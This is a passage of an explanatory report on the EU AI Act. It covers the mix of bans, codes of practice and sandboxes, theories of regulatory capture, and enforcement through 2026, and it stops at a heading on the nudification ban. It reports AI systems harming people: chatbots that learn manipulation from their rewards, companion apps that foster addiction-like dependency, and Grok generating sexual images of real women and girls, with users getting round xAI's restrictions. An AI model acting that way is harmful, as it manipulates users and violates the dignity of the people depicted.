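# Bans, codes of practice and sandboxes in EU AI regulation: the reasoning behind the mix and the evidence so far

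## How the EU combines bans, codes and test schemes, and why

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. A second law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "2026 amendment"), changed parts of it from 27 July 2026. The Act binds providers, which are companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the European market, and deployers, which are organisations that use a system in their own work. Providers have the same duties whether they are based inside or outside the EU.

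The EU AI Act combines instruments that legislators more often use separately. It bans a few uses of AI outright. It states many other duties in broad terms and leaves the details to further documents, including codes of practice, which companies help write and may choose to sign. It also requires member states to set up sandboxes, in which companies develop or test AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and an agreed plan. Supporters say this combination lets the law adapt to a technology that changes faster than parliaments legislate, while critics say it lets the regulated companies shape the law in their favour. Both draw on theories of regulation that are decades older than the Act.

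### What the Act requires, and of whom

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked a group of experts for ethics guidelines and planned no new law. According to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the Commission later chose to legislate because the experts pointed out legal gaps, civil society groups demanded binding duties and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission also feared that member states would pass diverging rules and split the single market.

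The AI Act is essentially a product safety law, with stricter requirements for higher risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four risk levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of these bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, follows in December 2026. The second level, high-risk systems, includes AI inside products such as medical devices and stand-alone tools for purposes such as hiring or marking exams. The Act allows these systems, but their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are dealing with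 a machine. The fourth covers all other systems and adds no new requirements.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power products such as chatbots, have their own rules. Lawmakers added these rules after ChatGPT launched in November 2022; the Commission's draft of April 2021 had not included them. Every provider of such a model must document it, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Lawmakers added codes of practice later still, in the closing negotiations, after France, Germany and Italy had asked in November 2023 for self-regulation of these models in place of rules they considered untested. Neither the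 European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had proposed codes in its own version of the text.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Parliament and the Council, in Article 5 of the Act | Every provider and deployer | A fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and other groups; the Commission's AI Office runs the process | Companies that sign; the duty behind the code binds the others too | No fine for breaking the code as such; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the duty behind it |
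| Code of conduct | Companies or their associations, with official encouragement | Companies that adopt it | No penalty under the AI Act |
| Sandbox | The company and the supervising authority agree a plan, within limits that the law sets | The participating company | The authority can suspend or end the test; the company loses its protection from fines if it departs from the plan |

For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while for small firms it is the lower. A company with a turnover of €200 million that broke a ban would risk a fine of up to €35 million, since 7% of its turnover is only €14 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk up to €7 billion for breaking a ban and up to €3 billion for breaching most other duties.

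One product can fall under several of these regimes at once. A call centre that uses software to read emotions from its own staff's voices breaks a ban, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. If it uses the same software on callers, the system is high-risk. The software's provider must then meet the full list of requirements, on a timetable that the 2026 amendment delayed, and the call centre must tell the callers what it is doing. A tool that sorts written complaints by tone falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inference from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so it probably carries no new duty. Its provider could still adopt a code of conduct for it, with commitments such as regular tests for bias.

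Now suppose the company is developing a version that detects distress in calls to a health line, and cannot tell which requirements apply or how to meet them. It can apply to join a sandbox and work this out with the authority. The bans still apply in the sandbox, so the company could not use it to test whether the software detects boredom in office workers. Codes of practice would hardly concern the company, because they cover general-purpose models and the labelling of AI-generated content.

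### Why lawmakers fix some rules and leave others open

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), sets out the economics of choosing between two kinds of law. A rule specifies what the law requires before anyone acts, such as driving no faster than 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as driving with reasonable care, leaves a court or agency to decide afterwards what the law required. This report calls Kaplow's standards "open norms", because the harmonised standards of EU law are detailed technical documents and closer to his rules. Rules cost more to write because the legislator must first work out what the right conduct is. Once the law is in force, open norms cost more to use, since every company must pay for advice on what they mean and every judge must interpret them again. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out cheaply,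 in advance, what it requires.

The comparison therefore depends on how often the law will apply. A rule is the better choice when the total it saves the people who consult it, before it goes out of date, is greater than the extra cost of writing it. If a rule costs an extra €1 million to work out and saves each company €2,000 in legal advice, it pays for itself after 500 uses. If the technology changes after 100 uses, the legislator has wasted most of the money and must start again. A rule suits the ban on scraping faces from the internet, because many companies could take up the practice and it will mean much the same in ten years. Rules are a poor fit for testing the most capable AI models, which few companies build and whose methods change within months. For these models the Act sets an open norm, "assess and mitigate systemic risks", and a code of practice supplies the content. A code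 falls between Kaplow's two categories. As with a rule, somebody fills in the norm before companies act, but this happens after the legislature has finished, and the result is cheaper to revise.

Rapid change creates a further difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily steer it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. For harms that nobody can yet specify, that advice favours rules that an authority can revise without a new act of parliament. When legislators already recognise a harm, they no longer have this reason to wait, and it is easiest to act before employers have bought the software.

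It is less clear how well the harms behind the bans were understood. When it prepared the law, the Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Act lists banned practices without giving general criteria for an unacceptable risk, and governments and members of parliament added and removed items during negotiations. In several cases, legislators agreed that a practice offends human dignity or equality but had not measured how often it injures anyone. That moral judgement is a respectable ground for a ban, but it differs from the economic argument, and further evidence may do little to change it.

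The theories so far concern how rules are written. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked how an agency should enforce them when some companies mean well and others do not. They proposed that the agency start with persuasion, escalate if a company fails to respond, and forgive when it complies. In their example, the agency moves from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. They drew the sequence as a pyramid because most cases should end at the broad base, with persuasion. The intermediate steps matter because an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air will almost never do so, and the station's owners know that. And if penalties do not rise over time, a company can save money by haggling over a rule it will eventually obey.

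A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Its base is self-regulation. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state steps in when private enforcement fails. The third level is ordinary state regulation with discretionary punishment, and the peak is state regulation with automatic punishment. The AI Act's codes of practice are close to enforced self-regulation. If no adequate code emerges, the Commission can move up a level by writing common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure that needs no new law.

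The resemblance between this pyramid and the Commission's familiar drawing of four risk levels is partly coincidental. Ayres and Braithwaite sort companies by how they behave, whereas the Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. A provider's behaviour therefore neither exempts it from a ban nor moves its chatbot into Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. The theory does support bans indirectly. Persuasion at the base works only if everyone believes in the penalties at the top, so some of the law has to be fixed and severe. Bans also suit practices where even one instance is intolerable, because a regulator that starts with advice tolerates the first instance. Where the proper limits of conduct are still in doubt, talking to companies is less burdensome than a ban and teaches the regulator more.

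The evidence for "speak softly and carry a big stick" was thin when the book appeared. In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, one cluster had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil rigs, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and admitted that the data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies.

The prospect of a law, like the prospect of a fine, can push companies to regulate themselves. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studies self-regulation by European industry. It starts from the fact that politicians rely on companies in technically complex fields because companies have the expertise. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the threat that the state will legislate if companies do not regulate themselves. Suppose a voluntary commitment would cost an industry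 €2 million a year and would prevent a law costing €10 million a year. The commitment is worth making if the industry thinks the law would otherwise have more than a one in five chance of passing. The weakness of this arrangement is that companies have reason to promise just enough to make legislation look unnecessary, and to stop keeping their promises once the threat has passed.

Even a credible threat of legislation does not always make self-regulation work. Niclas Meyer studied the industry that moves containers between ship, rail and road, and found that companies took the Commission's threat very seriously but self-regulation still failed. Companies that would all gain from a common solution may still disagree about which one to adopt, or wait for others to bear the cost. The AI Act is meant to avoid part of this problem by making the duty law from the start and leaving only the detail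 to the code, so a company that rejects the code is still bound by the duty. On this theory too, a legislature that already knows what it wants to forbid has little to gain from bargaining with companies, since it does not need their expertise.

### How supporters expect the mix to shift

Adjustable rules are an advantage only if somebody learns from experience and adjusts them, a process called regulatory learning. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) maps how this should work under the Act. The bathtub is a diagram from sociology, used here to show pressure moving down one side and evidence moving up the other. At the bottom, providers and deployers must translate the law's general duties into software and tests, which produces evidence about which requirements work. A single company's experience is too little evidence to change a law, so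 bodies in the middle, such as national authorities and the AI Office, have to collect and compare evidence from many companies. At the top, the Commission can respond with guidance, binding measures or a proposal to amend the Act.

Suppose the voice-analysis company discovers in a sandbox that the usual accuracy test gives meaningless results on noisy telephone lines. The supervising authority reports this, and authorities in other countries report similar trouble. The Commission adds a warning to its guidelines. A European standards body then writes a better test into a harmonised standard, and any company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Voluntary codes of practice for general-purpose models can also become, in practice, rules for everyone. Under the Act, they are a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission can give a code "general validity"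 across the EU by implementing act.

Supporters also expect regulation to be loosened where it is no longer needed. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to show a willingness to "deregulate down the pyramids" when an industry performs well, and the AI Act lets the Commission take a use off the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk. The list of bans is the hardest part of the system to change because only Parliament and the Council can add to it or shorten it.

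Deckenbrunnen and colleagues find that the AI Act lacks a clear technical basis for passing evidence from sandboxes up to authorities at scale, because nobody has settled how to record test results so that they can be compared across sandboxes. They also report that companies hesitate to enter sandboxes. A firm with a medical product, for instance, fears that it could still be penalised under medical device law, and there are few success stories to reassure it. If companies stay away, sandboxes will produce no evidence, and any later changes to the rules will be based on something else, most likely what companies tell officials in meetings.

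### Capture

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the rival account, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to Stigler, an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the American aviation regulator had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Railways used state weight limits to restrict competition from lorries. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry that served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, to carry twice the load of one that served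 two or more.

The idea in Stigler's article is now called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. He also claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, identifies the words "as a rule" as the article's most obvious weakness. This criticism seems right, because a theory that nearly all regulation serves the industry gives no way to distinguish captured rules from sound ones.

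Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offered a more demanding definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define regulation as captured when the regulated industry, by its intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show a pattern, a loss to the public, and a causal link to what the industry did. A code that companies like does not meet this test, and neither does one successful lobbying campaign. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good but less than they should.

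Capture can make rules stricter as well as looser. Conversable Economist's post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that a costly safety rule, even a beneficial one, burdens large companies less than small ones. Established drug makers can afford the trials that the American drug regulator requires far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised the cost of compliance. By this logic, a leading AI company might welcome a demanding code because it already employs staff who can meet it. But a rule can hurt smaller rivals without anyone intending it, and under Carpenter and Moss's definition, such unintended harm does not prove capture. Stigler also noted that politics tends to favour small companies. Under the American oil import quotas, for example, the smallest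 refineries received rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. The AI Act similarly sets lower fines for small firms.

Capture is hard to prevent because the conditions that encourage regulators and companies to cooperate also encourage capture. Ayres and Braithwaite treat regulation as a repeated game. In any single encounter, the company gains by evading the rule and the agency gains by punishing, although both would do better if they cooperated. If they expect to meet many times, cooperation becomes worthwhile. Consistent with this, the Australian survey found that regulators prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, in one industry, through the same inspectors, many of whom had worked in that industry. Favours and sympathies also build up under these conditions. Supervision of general-purpose AI meets several of them, since a single AI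 Office oversees a handful of large providers. The usual precautions against capture are to rotate staff and limit officials' discretion, but *Tripartism*, an article by Ayres and Braithwaite that preceded their book, argues that these also weaken cooperation.

Their own remedy is to admit a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public-interest group receives all the information that the regulator has, joins the negotiations between regulator and company, and has the same right as the regulator to go to court. Their simplest example is an elected union safety representative who accompanies the factory inspector, reads the report and can bring a case if the inspector will not. Because such a group can itself be captured, rival groups must be able to compete for its place. The group can also be self-interested. Car rental firms might defend the quality of cars, and by analogy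 the smaller businesses that build products on general-purpose models might monitor the companies that supply those models.

The AI Act adopts only part of tripartism. Civil society groups may help draw up codes of practice, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may lodge a complaint, but nobody outside government receives the regulator's files or its power to prosecute. Tripartism is also an awkward fit for drafting codes, which is a form of rule-writing. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for applying rules that a legislature has already settled, and they warned that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. Hundreds of participants can attend a consultation without any of them having the staff to contest a technical point, and the right to take part gives little influence to groups that cannot pay for expert help.

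Flexibility and capture can look alike from outside. A code that hardens into law may carry tested knowledge or merely the preferences of whoever wrote it, and a rule that lawmakers drop may have been useless or may only have been inconvenient. Some observations nevertheless count for one reading more than the other:

- **Evidence before the change.** Published test results, incident reports or sandbox findings that precede a revision favour flexibility. A revision that follows private meetings or a threat not to sign, with no new facts, favours capture.
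- **Direction over time.** Rules that tighten in some places and loosen in others suggest learning. Capture is the likelier explanation when successive drafts keep moving towards what the largest companies asked for.
- **Who can afford to comply.** It speaks for flexibility if small companies sign codes and enter sandboxes. A costly requirement that large companies campaigned for, and that drives smaller ones out, is Stigler's case.
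- **Access.** Public-interest groups that see the same drafts as the companies, at the same time, can contest them. A separate channel for companies is a warning sign.
- **Response to refusal.** A supervisor who escalates when a company declines to cooperate keeps the threat alive; one who postpones or withdraws the duty, without evidence that it was mistaken, teaches companies that refusal pays.
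- **Hardening against resistance.** Voluntary commitments that become binding over the objections of the companies concerned are difficult to explain as capture.

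## The eight original bans

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that no safeguard can make lawful, but several of the eight original bans depend on thresholds and exceptions. The Commission took 135 pages to explain the bans.

### From four bans to eight

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, recall that the idea of prohibitions was controversial. A leaked version of the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. The April 2021 proposal contained four bans: two on manipulation, one on social scoring, and one on live facial recognition by the police. The last ban already had exceptions.

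The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. They agreed on a joint text in December 2023, and it became law in 2024.

| Ban | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Changes by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation and deception | Subliminal techniques only, with intent | The Council added effects that nobody intended; Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques and a threshold of "significant" harm |
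| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Age and disability | The Council added social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Public authorities only | The Council and Parliament both extended it to companies |
| Predicting an individual's crimes | Absent | Parliament added it; the final text covers only predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Absent | Parliament added it |
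| Emotion recognition | Absent | Parliament added it for workplaces, education, police and border control; the final text keeps only the first two, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits, using biometric data | Absent | Parliament added it; the final text has a shorter list of traits and spares the labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three exceptions | Parliament deleted the exceptions; the Council won them back, with more safeguards |

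All four of the new bans therefore came from Parliament, and governments secured most of the cuts to them. The largest cuts benefited police forces and border guards, who are among the users the bans would have restrained. This fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the beneficiary was the state and not an industry, but a regulated party still helped write its own exceptions.

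The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to these bans. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities works like the manipulation ban but depends on who the target is. It covers, for example, a system that steers older people with reduced cognitive capacity towards unnecessary insurance. Social scoring, which means rating people on their social behaviour or personality, is illegal when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Ordinary credit scoring stays legal as a high-risk use. The ban on crime prediction does not cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen or helps an officer assess verifiable facts about a suspect. The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership,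 religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as the face, but not systems that sort people by their clothes or a visible cross.

The scraping ban, the simplest of the eight, covers AI tools that indiscriminately collect faces from the internet or security camera footage to build or expand a facial recognition database. It still applies if a company scrapes one group of people at a time or respects websites' opt-out signals. Only data protection law applies to a database completed before February 2025. A company may also still collect faces to train a model that generates images of fictitious people, because that model doesn't identify anyone.

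### Manipulation

The manipulation ban covers a practice only if it involves a particular kind of technique, a distorted decision and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines include images that flash by too quickly for conscious notice, messages tailored to a person's weaknesses, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it to be, because a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or from the way its developers reward it. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count if the provider took suitable precautions. The guidelines treat false statements that language models produce by accident in much the same way, provided the company has warned its users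 and keeps the system out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

Next, the technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour. A distortion is material if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The standard is usually the average member of the group the system affects, an idea borrowed from consumer law. If a system personalises its approach, an authority may consider the particular individual instead.

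Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. An authority should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging self-harm counts as significant harm, while bruises and passing discomfort normally do not.

The guidelines describe two companion apps. One uses human-like emotional cues that make its users dependent, with addiction-like behaviour and a risk of suicide, and is the kind of system the ban is aimed at. The other also has a human-like design that makes users more engaged, but it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment and is lawful. The two could look identical at launch and differ only in how they affect users over the following months, so a careful provider has to test for dependency before launch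 and keep monitoring for it afterwards.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on false and misleading output from generative AI, argues that the ban misses much of chatbots' persuasion, which works through plausible and often accurate answers. The paper assumes that the ban requires intent, but under the guidelines intent is sufficient, not necessary. Accuracy is not a complete defence either, because the guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The paper's objection to the harm threshold is stronger. A chatbot that nudges millions of people slightly towards worse decisions may never cause any one of them harm that an authority could call significant. The guidelines let authorities consider the scale of a harm, but they also require a material effect on individuals.

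### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has no harm threshold. It covers any AI system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data in these settings, unless the system is used for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. They doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they noted that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse. The scientific doubts apply equally to shoppers, so only the imbalance of power explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and educational institutions.

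The European Commission reads most of the terms broadly. "Emotion" includes an angry attitude, and "workplace" includes video calls, delivery vans and job interviews. Physical states such as pain and tiredness are not emotions, so a system may alert a drowsy driver. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but using a system to infer from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy breaks the ban. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but may not use the same software to detect anxiety.

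The exceptions are narrow. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and detecting burnout or general stress among staff does not qualify. "Safety" refers to life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

In two places the guidelines are more lenient than the wording of the ban. First, they apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, a condition Article 5 does not mention. The Commission took it from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, for consistency. Under this reading, software may legally infer staff's moods from the text of their emails but not from their typing rhythm. Second, the guidelines let call centres use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach the personnel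 department or affect anyone's career, although the ban's only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Both readings are sensible, but a court could reject them.

### Live facial recognition by the police

The Act's term is "real-time remote biometric identification", which also covers recognition by voice or gait. The ban applies when a system is used for law enforcement to identify people in a place open to the public, at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay. It is the only one of the eight bans that forbids only the use of a system, so companies may sell such systems and police may install cameras capable of this kind of identification.

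Each element of the ban excludes some uses. A passport gate is not remote, because travellers knowingly step up to it. Scanning concertgoers as they arrive counts as real-time use by the police, but running the recording through the same software after an incident does not. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a delay significant once the person has probably left the scene. A shopping centre that looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf is not engaged in law enforcement, but the ban applies if the police entrust it with the same search.

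Even the police may use live recognition for three purposes, when strictly necessary:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect or convicted offender in one of 16 categories of serious crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, where national law provides for a maximum sentence of at least four years.

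The Act does not itself authorise anything. A country that wants to use an exception must first pass a law on it, and without one the ban is total there. The procedure then has several steps:

1. The police assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before its first use and register it in a non-public part of an EU database.
2. For each use, they send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. A prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough.
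3. That body approves the search only if it is necessary and proportionate, and limits its duration, area and targets.
4. In an emergency the police may start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they stop and delete everything.
5. No decision that harms a person may rest on the system's output alone.
6. The police notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

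The guidelines apply this to a city festival. Police who compare every visitor with a general list of wanted people break the ban, even if the list includes drug traffickers. If they have a photograph of one trafficker and reason to believe he will attend, they may be able to search for him. They cannot search for a burglar this way, however precise the description, because burglary is not on the list of crimes.

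### Whether a ban that needs 135 pages gives certainty

Kaplow's case for fixed rules depends on people knowing in advance what the law requires, but the Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Versions in all official EU languages followed on 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines were meant to provide legal certainty but were not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* (2025). Only the Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of Article 5, which contains the bans.

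This matters more for some bans than for others. Most companies would understand the scraping ban without the guidance, which mainly closes loopholes. The facial recognition ban is complicated, but it applies to police forces, which have lawyers, and a judge normally checks each search beforehand. The emotion recognition ban is clear in typical cases but disputable in borderline ones. The manipulation ban, by contrast, is an open norm in Kaplow's sense, because "appreciably", "reasonably likely" and "significant" all require a judgement on the facts. It carries the highest fines in the Act but gives chatbot makers little of the certainty that usually justifies a ban.

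However, the moral case for banning covert manipulation does not depend on certainty. The guidelines are also easier to revise than the list of bans. The European Commission has promised to review them in light of enforcement, court rulings and new technology, so the interpretation of the bans can change while their wording stays the same, provided authorities bring cases.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

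For the first six months, nobody supervised the bans and there were no fines, although anyone affected could already ask a national court for an injunction. The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025. Member states had to name their authorities by the same date, and few were ready. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The count may miss countries that had chosen an authority the Commission hadn't listed, but a worker there who wanted to report an employer would have had the same difficulty finding out where to go. Later that month, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reported that differing national structures and a lack of capacity were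 making enforcement difficult.

The Act's chapter on market surveillance, which contains the right to complain, took effect only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that date as the start of enforcement of the bans and sets out who supervises which systems. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities supervise the rest. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *IMCO-LIBE AI Act Working Group*, told members of Parliament that many early commentators had taken the choice of a data protection body as a hint to national governments that they should choose one too. Denmark, for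 example, chose its digital agency instead.

That agency produced the first visible results, announcing in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections under the bans, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). Telemarketing is a sensible place to begin because call centres have recordings of their staff's voices and a motive to analyse them. At EU level, the AI Office has opened an online complaint tool, and member states compared their experience with the bans on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, their coordinating body (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office's procedures were unfinished in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time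 limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes safety incidents at AI developers as the first test of the Act. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic fall under the rules for general-purpose models, not Article 5.

No authority appears to have announced a fine or ordered a product off the market under the eight bans by early December 2026. A small national case could have gone unnoticed, since 27 countries publish their decisions separately and in many languages. Even a confirmed zero would reveal little, because full compliance and complete neglect would both produce no fines at this stage. Four months is a short time in which to open an investigation, hear the company and reach a decision. Violations are also hard to see from outside. An employee whose headset feeds an emotion detector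 may never find out. And if a vendor removed that feature in January 2025, the ban worked without producing a case. It would be more informative if authorities published how many companies they inspected and how many were in breach.

### Too narrow or too vague

Some critics find the bans too narrow, and others find them too broad. Among the first group, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the proposal banned manipulation only when it was intended, which left out systems that manipulate as a by-product. Lawmakers responded by adding the words "or the effect". Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now then objected that the final text still lets police and border authorities use emotion recognition, lets police run facial recognition on recordings, and bans crime prediction only when the software considers nothing beyond a person's profile.

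An example in the guidelines supports them. Police use street cameras and photographs from social media to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the city. Article 5 does not apply because the police search recordings.

Defenders reply that a practice can escape the bans and still be illegal. In *Glukhin v Russia*, the case behind the protest example, the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition disproportionate. The Dutch data protection authority stopped a supermarket from using live facial recognition against shoplifters, which the AI Act's ban would not have covered. Defenders also argue that most systems that narrowly avoid a ban are high-risk and must meet the Act's detailed requirements. This argument is weaker than it was, because those requirements now start only on 2 December 2027, as the European Commission confirmed when enforcement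 began. Until then, a shop that uses AI to read its customers' emotions must tell them so and obey data protection law, but the system's supplier does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

The opposite complaint is that nobody can tell what the manipulation ban covers, so cautious companies will abandon lawful products. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warned during the negotiations that the draft lacked usable definitions of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, and proposed some. The final Act does not define these terms or "significant harm". Because the fines are so high, companies have good reason to avoid anything that might fall under the ban, and small ones cannot easily pay for advice on what is allowed.

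The European Commission has responded by reading the bans narrowly, explicitly because the fines are so high, and by describing what remains safe. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. A chatbot may even use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. Companies that are open about how a system works, give users control and follow industry standards are less likely to break the ban. This should reassure most advertisers and app developers. The argument that the ban deters lawful products still rests more on reasoning about incentives than on known examples of abandoned products. But people who think the ban is too narrow can cite each exception made to reassure companies that find it too vague.

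## The ban on AI nudification systems

In July 2026, just under two years after the AI Act came into force, lawmakers added a ninth ban to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The best-known of these systems are "nudification" apps. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and an image model replaces the clothes with an invented naked body. The face is still real, so viewers may take the result for a genuine photograph.

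### Nudification apps and the Grok affair

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, cites research finding that up to 95% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to non-consensual pornography, including about one in six of the women. That count includes weak evidence, such as leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. They also found pages that showed a biography or portrait of one of 22 members next to a link to a nudification tool.

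In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days users were undressing real women and girls with it, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at three million in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day, Eunews reported. The two groups probably counted different things, but both figures suggest wide use. People could now make these images with a chatbot on a mainstream social network instead of a specialised app.

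xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked it for all users in places where such images are illegal. AI Forensics found that users could still get round the restrictions. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. It also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

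A Commission spokesperson called the images "clearly illegal", but the software that made them was legal. The Digital Services Act governs how platforms deal with illegal content and does not ban the sale of tools that produce it. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March the Commission told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (Irish Times, 2026) adds that the bans did not cover even apps that generate child abuse imagery. The manipulation ban was little help because it protects people whose decisions a system distorts, and the person in the picture has made no decision.

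### How the ban became law

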